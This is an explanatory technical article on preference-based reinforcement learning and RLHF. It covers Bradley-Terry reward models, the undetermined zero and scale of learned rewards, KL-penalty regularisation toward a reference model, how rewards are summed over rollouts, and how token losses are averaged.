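# Reward normalisation and reference-model regularisation in preference-based reinforcement learning

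## How a policy is trained from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an AI system from judgements about which of two outputs is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives the system's behaviour a numerical score, and trains the system to raise that score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A person can still recognise a good attempt, so preference-based methods fit a reward function to people's judgements and then train the system to score highly on it. For language models, this approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human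 feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

Two parts of the method, reward normalisation and reference-model regularisation, have a large effect on the outcome. Reward normalisation rescales the learned rewards before training uses them. Reference-model regularisation penalises the policy for drifting away from an earlier model, usually the one it started from. Both make sense only in the context of the whole training loop.

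The policy is the model being trained. It assigns probabilities to actions or, in a language model, to possible next tokens (words or fragments of words). A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, either an episode in a simulator or a full response to a prompt. The reward model is a second network that takes a rollout, or one step of it, and outputs a number.

1. The policy produces rollouts.
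2. People, or another AI model in their place, look at pairs of rollouts (or short pieces of them) and pick the better one.
3. An optimiser adjusts the reward model until its numbers predict the recorded choices as well as they can.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy so that rollouts with a high predicted reward become more probable.

In the 2017 system, people compared new rollouts while the reward model trained on their choices and the policy trained on rewards from the latest version of the reward model. Later work on language models has mostly run these steps in sequence, collecting a large batch of comparisons first and training the policy afterwards. Either way, the reward model saves human labour. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment, because the reward model scored the rest.

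### From choices to a reward

Step 3 needs a link between numbers and choices. Nearly all of this literature takes it from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives $r_A$ to rollout A and $r_B$ to rollout B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

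The right-hand form is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo scores gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

Fitting the reward model is then ordinary supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the usual loss by maximum likelihood. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. Suppose the model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training on a comparison changes the reward difference in proportion to the probability that the model assigned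 to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly with confidence therefore has little effect. Because the loss depends only on differences between rewards, the data do not determine the level of the rewards, and their unit is nearly as arbitrary.

The 2017 system allowed for human judgements that don't fit the formula. It counted a tie as half a vote for each side and left out pairs that the person could not compare. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better. Under that assumption, a reward difference of 1 predicts a 71% chance that the person chooses the higher-reward option, instead of 73%, and the predicted chance never exceeds 95%.

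### From a reward to an update

Once the reward model exists, what remains is a standard reinforcement learning problem. The algorithms in common use here are policy-gradient methods, which all build on one expression for the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ (for a language model, the prompt plus the text so far), $a_t$ is the action the policy took, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gave to that action. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The weight $A_t$ measures how good the action turned out to be. The update makes the action more probable if $A_t$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger magnitude produces a larger change. Computing the update requires only sampled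 rollouts and their scores, not derivatives of the simulator or the reward model. Averaged over many samples, the update points in the direction that raises expected reward.

The simplest weight is the total reward of the rollout, but it makes training noisy. If two rollouts have rewards of 5 and 7, both weights are positive, so training pushes both rollouts upwards, and only the small difference between two large pushes favours the better one. Subtracting 6 from each reward turns the weights into −1 and +1. The number subtracted is the baseline, and the result is the advantage, which is how much better than expected an action or rollout did. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out. Practitioners use a running average of rewards, the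 average reward of other responses to the same prompt, or a value function, which is another network trained to predict the reward still to come from a given point.

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so it helps to take several gradient steps on each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that doing this naively often ruins the policy because the updates are too large. The paper's method, PPO, computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio has moved more than a set fraction from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the action stops contributing to the update. With the fraction at 0.2, an action with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 10% stops contributing once its probability passes 12%. On seven simulated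 robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this setting averaged 0.82. The same objective without any limit averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than a random policy on one task. PPO later became the usual algorithm for RLHF.

### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, were the first to show that learning from preferences, which others had already tried, could work at the scale of deep reinforcement learning. PPO was not yet available to them, and they used two older policy-gradient methods, one for Atari video games and another for simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. The reward model scored every time step, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the sum of the scores over each clip. The system had several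 reward models, usually three, each fitted to a different resampling of the data. It averaged their outputs and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move forward, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward function. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which the computer picked whichever clip had the higher true reward, the results were slightly better than with the true reward. This is probably because the learned reward function also rewarded behaviour that tends to come before success, which made it easier to learn from.

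The Atari results were more mixed. Each of the seven games used 5,500 human comparisons. Synthetic labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but did not match it on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the system failed to clear the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, so small gaps between human and synthetic labels are unreliable.

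In the best-known result, the hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers gave in under an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for this behaviour, and the result has no benchmark score.

Two of the follow-up experiments are relevant to normalisation and regularisation. In the first, the researchers replaced comparisons with numerical scores for each clip. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that predicting them became a hard regression problem. Comparisons avoid this problem by discarding the scale of the rewards, which then has to be set another way. In the second, the researchers collected all comparisons at the start of training. The policy moved on to situations that the reward model had never seen, and the predicted reward no longer matched the true one. In Pong, this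 sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as the full system did, and another is to limit how far the policy moves.

### The loop in language models

Reference-model regularisation was added when researchers began training language models from comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with people choosing the best of four continuations. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of its writing, and people preferred the result to the original model's 86% of the time. Training it to summarise took 60,000 choices and produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the article.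 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labellers more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests with a team of 40 contractors, and people preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several training stages by late 2026, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

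When the policy is a language model, an action is a token and a rollout is a response. The 2017 robots started from random behaviour, but a language model is already competent, and training can damage the abilities it has. Ziegler and colleagues therefore reduced the reward by a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and most later RLHF has done the same.

The penalty needs a measure of distance between two models, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

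$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

the average, over outputs $y$ drawn from the policy, of the log of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model does. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives each 50%, and after training the policy gives yes 80% and no 20%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Identical models have a divergence of zero, and a policy that always answered yes would be at ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The order matters: with the two models swapped, the 80/20 example comes to 0.22.

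The divergence adds up over the tokens in a response. If each of 24 tokens diverged by 0.19 nats, the total would be 4.6 nats. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats over 24-token continuations in one set of experiments.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms, including a variant of PPO, also use KL divergence to limit how much a single update changes the policy. Schulman and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.02 for the first PPO update on one robot task. Because this kind of limit starts afresh at every update, the policy can still move far from its starting point over many updates. A penalty towards a fixed reference model instead depends on the policy's total distance from that model.

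Designers of such systems must make three choices, and the early systems made them in different ways. The first is how to sum rewards over a rollout. The 2017 system scored every time step and gave later rewards less weight, while Stiennon and colleagues gave one score to a whole summary. The second is how to scale the rewards. Christiano and colleagues kept the spread fixed throughout training, Ziegler and colleagues set the mean and variance using samples from the starting model, and Stiennon and colleagues fixed only the zero point. The third is whether to keep the policy close to the previous update, keep it close to the starting model, or use no reference model, which Lambert notes is the case in much recent training on reasoning tasks. The choices depend on one another. For example, training subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so a penalty that restrains the policy firmly when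 rewards differ by 1 may hardly restrain it when they differ by 10.

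## What comparisons leave open: the zero and the unit of reward

A reward model trained on comparisons outputs numbers such as 3.2 or −7, which have meaning only relative to one another. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1, because the added 100 cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula.

For language models, the zero is even less certain. People compare two responses to the same prompt and never a response to one prompt with a response to another, so a different constant can be added for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as

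$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $C$ is any function of the prompt. Both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. If a reward model gives 3 to a sonnet and 1 to a piece of code, the comparisons provide no reason to think that the sonnet is the better response.

*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for rewards to share one zero. The items must form a strongly connected graph, in which a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. No such chain connects responses to different prompts. One network scores all the prompts, so its shared parameters give each prompt some level of reward, but that level depends on how the network happens to generalise.

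In simulated control, people compare clips that start in different situations, so the comparisons usually leave only one constant in the reward undetermined. Christiano and colleagues used clips of the same length within each task, so adding a constant to the reward at every time step changed both totals equally. Clips of different lengths would have determined the zero too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparing a single step with an empty clip, whose total is zero, reveals the step's absolute reward.

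### Why the unit depends on disagreement

Rescaling the rewards does change the predictions. Doubling every reward raises a predicted preference of 73% to 88%. When a fraction $p$ of the judgements favour A, the loss is lowest at

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0.4 for 60% agreement, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The unit of reward is therefore a measure of how consistently people choose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model in which each response's score is partly random and the response with the higher score wins. If the rewards and the randomness both doubled, every choice would stay the same. The formula avoids this ambiguity by assuming a fixed amount of randomness.

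Consistency also depends on the labellers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who attend only partly to what they compare, and shows that choices alone cannot separate reward from attention or from default habits such as a liking for familiar formats. A reward difference of 0.4 could mean that two responses are nearly equal, or that one is much better and tired labellers often missed it. Uneven attention can also make it impossible to fit all the comparisons on a single scale. On a single scale, if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2, and labellers who attend more closely to some pairs than to others will generally break this rule. The fitted rewards are then a compromise between inconsistent comparisons, which can reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought.

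If people never disagree, their comparisons don't determine the unit of reward. Suppose people compare the same two responses, A and B, many times. The table shows the average loss if everyone chooses A and if 90% do.

| Reward difference | Loss if 100% choose A | Loss if 90% choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

With 10% dissent, the loss is lowest at a reward difference near 2.2, because larger differences make the dissenting votes add much more to the loss. With no dissent, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the difference grows, so no finite difference is best. If a dataset has only one label per pair, no pair shows any dissent. Similar pairs sometimes have opposite labels, which restrains the rewards, but a large network can learn to tell those pairs apart.

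Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data and Bradley-Terry noise, comparisons determine the scale of the rewards. Perfectly consistent comparisons do not, because they stay the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. Noisy labels are therefore more informative than noiseless ones. The result relies heavily on the noise having exactly the Bradley-Terry form, which human mistakes are unlikely to have.

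### Growth during training

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, study this growth for ordinal feedback, where labellers also say how much better one response is. Along with the reward model, their method learns a set of thresholds that divide the possible reward differences into bands, one for each strength of preference. They prove that if a model puts every training example in the correct band, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so training has no finite optimum. An example in the wrong band adds a loss that rises roughly in proportion to the multiplier, so such errors can stop the growth.

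They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset with seven levels of preference. The thresholds grew throughout training, the outermost ones most. A penalty on the squared thresholds stopped the growth. With a weight of 0.1, the thresholds settled after several abrupt jumps, and with a weight of 1, they settled within the first 100,000 steps. But the top band has no upper edge, so the loss still falls as the difference grows for pairs with the strongest label.

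Unlimited growth also makes mistakes look more certain. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordinal model with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with reward differences of up to 20, which the formula converts to odds of nearly 500 million to one. The ordinal model made 282 errors, none larger than 2.5. The average error fell from 3.8 to 0.5, which they interpret as better calibration. Part of that fall may only reflect a change of unit, because the penalty on the thresholds probably shrinks the correct differences too. The number of errors is safer evidence because it does not depend on the unit.

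Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked inside the network for the source of the growth. A reward model computes its output by multiplying a vector of internal activations by a final layer of weights. In their experiments, the size of the final layer stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the activations for chosen and rejected responses grew steadily during one pass through the data.

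### What common remedies do to the unit

Weight decay penalises large parameters, which discourages very large rewards. The unit of reward then depends on the strength of the decay as well as on the labels. Christiano and colleagues used a penalty of this kind and adjusted its strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Afsharrad and colleagues tried weight decay and found no improvement.

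Label smoothing treats each choice as less than certain, and the designer in effect sets the unit of reward by choosing how certain. If training counts a choice as 95% for the winner and 5% for the loser, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of ln 19, or about 2.9, even when the labels are perfectly consistent. One scheme for ordinal feedback uses targets of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for four strengths of preference, which correspond to reward differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

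The similar-looking allowance for random answers in the 2017 system does not stop the growth, because with consistent labels the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches its 95% cap. The allowance also changes the unit of reward, since 90% agreement requires a reward difference of 2.8 instead of 2.2.

Centring penalties mainly set the zero of the reward scale. Eisenstein and colleagues penalise the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls them towards equal and opposite values. Rewards of 10 and −10 incur no penalty, so the difference between them can still grow. Hong, Lee and colleagues penalise the squared average reward of a whole training batch. In their experiments, this made the activations less spread out and the reward models more accurate on unfamiliar prompts and responses. A language model trained with the centred reward model wrote 40% shorter responses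 and had a 7% higher win rate. Why this works is unclear. The square of a batch average pushes every reward in the batch equally, although Hong, Lee and colleagues argue that the penalty pushes hardest on extreme rewards.

Other methods change the loss. A hinge loss stops training on a pair once the reward difference reaches a chosen margin, so the margin sets the unit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's loss, separate from any penalty on the policy, and proves that the resulting loss has a single finite optimum.

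*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives up a common unit of reward by learning a separate scale $\tau$ for each pair. The best reward difference becomes $\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with a small $\tau$ for ambiguous pairs and a large one for clear pairs. If $\tau$ is limited to between 0.1 and 5, a pair with 60% agreement ($p = 0.6$) could end up with a difference of 0.04, and a pair with 95% agreement with a difference of 14.7. The ordinary loss would give 0.4 and 2.9. The method intentionally allows very large differences.

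Experiments with the method used three simulated robots and preference labels computed from the true reward. On the hopper, the average return rose from 1,325 to 1,692, although the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 92.1% to 91.4%. The other two robots improved by 6% and 9%. The method has extra settings to tune, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the results suggest that two reward models can order pairs about equally well but train noticeably different policies.

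### Which changes leave the best policy unchanged

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to recover a reward function behaviourally equivalent to the true one. By that standard, an undetermined zero or unit of reward matters only if it changes which policy is best.

Without a penalty, multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy's expected reward is multiplied by the same constant. Other changes that preserve the order of rewards can change which policy is best when outcomes involve chance. Suppose one action always earns 2 and another earns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The first is better on average, 2 against 1.5. Squaring the rewards keeps their order but makes the second action better, 4.5 against 4. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry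 Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model need only preserve order. Preserving order is enough for picking the best of several sampled responses, but not for every kind of training.

Training with a KL penalty is one of the exceptions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the best policy under the penalty as

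$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the coefficient of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding $C(x)$ to the rewards for prompt $x$ multiplies every term and $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. Multiplying the rewards by 10 does change the probabilities, and has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10.

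Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies trained with a bonus for randomness. Potential shaping adds to each step's reward the discounted change in some function of the state, so the total added over a rollout depends only on where it began. This leaves the policies unchanged, but rescaling the reward changes them. Regularised training therefore depends on the reward's scale, which even perfectly consistent labels do not determine.

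Adding a constant to the reward for each whole response does not change which policy is best. Adding a constant at every step can change it if rollout lengths vary, because the policy is then rewarded for making rollouts longer or shorter. Even a shift that leaves the best policy unchanged can make training noisier. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that some earlier systems dealt with this noise by subtracting the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt.

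### How the 2017 system set the zero and the unit

Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation (1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games). They regarded the scale as arbitrary and chose 0.05 to keep the training settings already used with the games' real rewards. They noted that they could instead have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for varying its actions.

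In the Atari experiments, the entropy bonus had a coefficient of 0.01. With that coefficient, a reward spread of 0.05 gives the same best policy as a spread of 1 with a coefficient of 0.2. The smaller spread also makes updates smaller, but a change in learning rate can make up for this. In the robot experiments, the training algorithm limited each update by KL divergence, so the reward scale had little influence on step size and mattered mostly through the entropy bonus. The bonus is a mild form of reference-model regularisation because, for a fixed set of actions, rewarding entropy is the same as penalising KL divergence from a policy that chooses among them uniformly at random.

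The system also normalised each reward model separately before averaging them. Suppose two models score clip A higher than clip B by 1, and a third scores B higher by 5, but the third model's rewards have a spread of 5 while the others' have a spread of 1. The raw average favours B by 1. After each model's rewards are divided by their spread, the average favours A by a third. The drawback is that a model loses its extra influence even when its large differences are justified.

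For language models, subtracting a single mean from each reward model's rewards is not enough to align their zeros, because comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Averaging the models' rewards is still safe, since the constants only shift the average by the same amount for every response to a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that taking the median or minimum is not safe. If one model's constant for a prompt is far below the others', the minimum is always that model's reward, and the other models have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their centring penalty to prevent this.

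## How rewards are added up over a rollout

A person comparing two clips gives one answer for the pair, but the policy acts at every step, so a system needs a rule that turns each clip's step rewards into a single number. Each rule assumes something about how the person judges. Suppose clip A lasts three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 4, and clip B lasts two steps, with rewards of 2 and 1. Adding the rewards predicts that the person will prefer A (4 against 3), while averaging them predicts B (1.5 against about 1.33).

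| Rule | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted choice | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, $\sum_t r_t$ | 4 | 3 | A, 73% | All steps count equally |
| Discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 2.5 | B, 82% | Earlier steps count more |
| Average per step, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | 1.33 | 1.5 | B, 54% | Typical quality counts, and length does not |
| Learned weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t r_t$ | 3.2 | 1.5 | A, 85% | A few moments decide the judgement |
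| Single final score | none per step | none per step | depends on the score | The person judges the finished whole |

The weighted sum in this example uses weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for clip A and 0.5 for each step of clip B. A discount factor of 0.5 is unusually low. With the more common 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value.

The plain sum is the usual choice in simulated control. Christiano and colleagues noted that it assumes the person doesn't care when things happen within a clip, and that discounting would also have been reasonable. A sum doesn't show which step earned the reward, so the network has to infer this from many clips. Comparing single frames would remove the ambiguity, but on the robot tasks it took far more comparisons to get the same results. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time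 to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

When all clips have the same length, the average reward is the sum divided by a constant. The two rules differ by more than scale only when lengths vary. For example, a clip of ten good steps and a clip of a hundred equally good steps have the same average, but the longer clip has ten times the total.

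The Preference Transformer, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a weighted sum of step rewards. An attention layer uses the whole clip to give each step a weight, and the network learns the weights and rewards together from the comparisons. This suits tasks where one event, such as a robot dropping an object, determines which clip is preferred. However, comparisons alone do not separate a step's importance from its reward, because a weight of 0.5 on a reward of 2 contributes as much as a weight of 0.25 on a reward of 4.

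### Whether people judge reward or shortfall

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute the assumption behind all these sums, which is that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it. They propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Their measure is regret:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

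Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from situation $s_t$ onwards under the best policy, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the same total if the policy first takes action $a_t$. The difference $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is zero for the best action and positive for any other. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to regret instead of reward, so the clip with less regret is the more likely choice.

Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts an even split between them. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because each wrong step wastes a move and needs another to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip. In another example, one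 car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while a second car avoids a crash but is scraped. The total-reward model favours the first car, because only the second has lost any reward so far.

Knox and colleagues asked paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare examples of a simulated delivery agent's behaviour. The agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. The evidence comes from one small grid world with deterministic moves. The regret model also depends on people recognising the best behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they know little about, and a learning system has to approximate $V^*$ and $Q^*$ before it can use the model.

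*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what a system learns if people judge by regret but it is trained as if they judged by summed reward. Instead of a reward, it learns the optimal advantage of each step, $Q^* - V^*$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. With an exact fit, the mistake would not change which policy is best, since only optimal behaviour keeps the total at zero. But adding a constant to every step does not change how clips of equal length compare, so a system trained on such clips may learn the advantage with a constant added.

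The choice between regret and summed reward matters little when comparing two complete responses to one prompt. Knox and colleagues show that the two give identical predictions when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance in how actions take effect. Complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions, since appending a chosen token to a text always gives the same result.

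### Rollouts of different lengths

When rollouts vary in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. A shift of 0.1 per step adds 10 over 100 steps and 100 over 1,000. This shift does not show up in comparisons between clips of equal length. In the grid example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step leaves every predicted comparison unchanged but makes the agent avoid the goal instead of hurrying to it.

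Normalisation routinely subtracts a mean from the rewards, which can change which of two rollouts has the higher total if their lengths differ. Suppose one rollout succeeds in 100 steps with an average reward of 0.3, and another wanders for 1,000 steps with an average of 0.1. Their totals are 30 and 100, so the longer rollout scores higher. The mean over all 1,100 steps is about 0.118, and subtracting it changes the totals to about 18 and −18, so the shorter rollout scores higher. After the subtraction, every step with a below-average reward lowers the total. A policy in a bad position therefore raises its total by ending the episode, even by falling over, and one in a good position does so by prolonging it.

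Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in grid worlds where episodes could end at different times. Without a workaround, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically badly with both human and synthetic preferences. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes so that human feedback would be the only guide to the task. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals information about the task that no human supplied. In the robot tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the system had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the learning algorithm, so that play looked like one continuous episode.

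The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation-learning algorithms, gives a general warning about this. In MountainCar, a standard test, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward teaches the policy to get there quickly. In CartPole, the episode ends when a balanced pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the policy to keep it up. A reward-learning method can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right, so success is weak evidence that it has learned what people want. The documentation cites an experiment in which one imitation method reached a third of expert performance without seeing any expert demonstrations.

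By default, imitation stops with an error if a user tries to train its version of the 2017 method on episodes of varying length. The user can override this check. According to the documentation, doing so is sometimes reasonable, for example when the condition that ends an episode is trivial (a robot falls over) and the target behaviour is complex (the robot solves a Rubik's cube).

### One score at the end of a response

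Most reward models for language give one score to the finished response. The score alone does not show which tokens deserve credit, so the training algorithm has to divide the credit among them.

The KL penalty, by contrast, has a natural value at every token. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on RLHF, writes the combined reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t & \text{if } t = T,\\ -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
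\qquad
\mathrm{KL}_t = \ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response before token $t$. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the log ratio for the sampled token alone, the simplest of several estimates of the divergence.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the code behind the 2019 work of Ziegler and colleagues, gives an example with the prompt "usually" and the three-token response ", he would". Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is zero. The table shows how the log probabilities might look after one update, with a score of 0.4 and the code's initial β of 0.15.

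| Token | Reference log probability | Policy log probability | $\mathrm{KL}_t$ | $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t$ | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | +0.050 | none | 0.050 |
| "he" | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | +0.006 | none | 0.006 |
| "would" | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | −0.095 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The policy has raised the probability of "would" from 2.1% to 3.9%, which reduces that token's reward by 0.095. It has lowered the probability of the comma from 3.6% to 2.6%, and because the comma was sampled, that token gets a small positive reward. A single token can have a negative $\mathrm{KL}_t$ even though the average over many samples from the policy cannot be negative. The three rewards add up to 0.361, which is the score of 0.4 minus a total penalty of 0.039. The blog post prints the KL term with a plus sign, which would reward the policy for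 moving away from the reference model. The term has to be subtracted, as in Lambert's formula.

The code uses a discount factor of 1, so the final score counts in full toward the first token's weight. Discounting would be far more damaging here than in a robot task that gives a reward at every step. With a factor of 0.99, a score that arrives 500 tokens later would count for less than 1% of its value. Knox and colleagues show that discounting has no effect on predicted preferences when each clip is a single step, as a whole response is here, so the comparisons cannot be used to determine the right factor.

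The KL penalty also tends to grow with response length, because it is added up over every token while the score is given only once. If the policy diverges by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.15, the expected penalty is 0.18 for a 24-token response and 3.75 for a 500-token one. The 2019 code mostly avoided this problem because, according to Hugging Face, it always sampled a fixed number of tokens, even past an end-of-text token. For its stylistic tasks, it cut each response at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and gave a score of −1 to responses that had none there. OpenAI's later summarisation code stopped at the end-of-text token, so response lengths could vary.

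### Dividing the loss by response length

Length can also affect training after the system has computed the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's to calculate an advantage, which is the same for every token in the response. There are several ways to average the token losses into one loss for the batch. Lambert illustrates them with a response of 5 tokens and another of 10. In the table, a token's weight is the number that multiplies its loss.

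| Averaging rule | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response | Short and long response in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Divide each response by a constant (here 10), then average across responses | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.50 |

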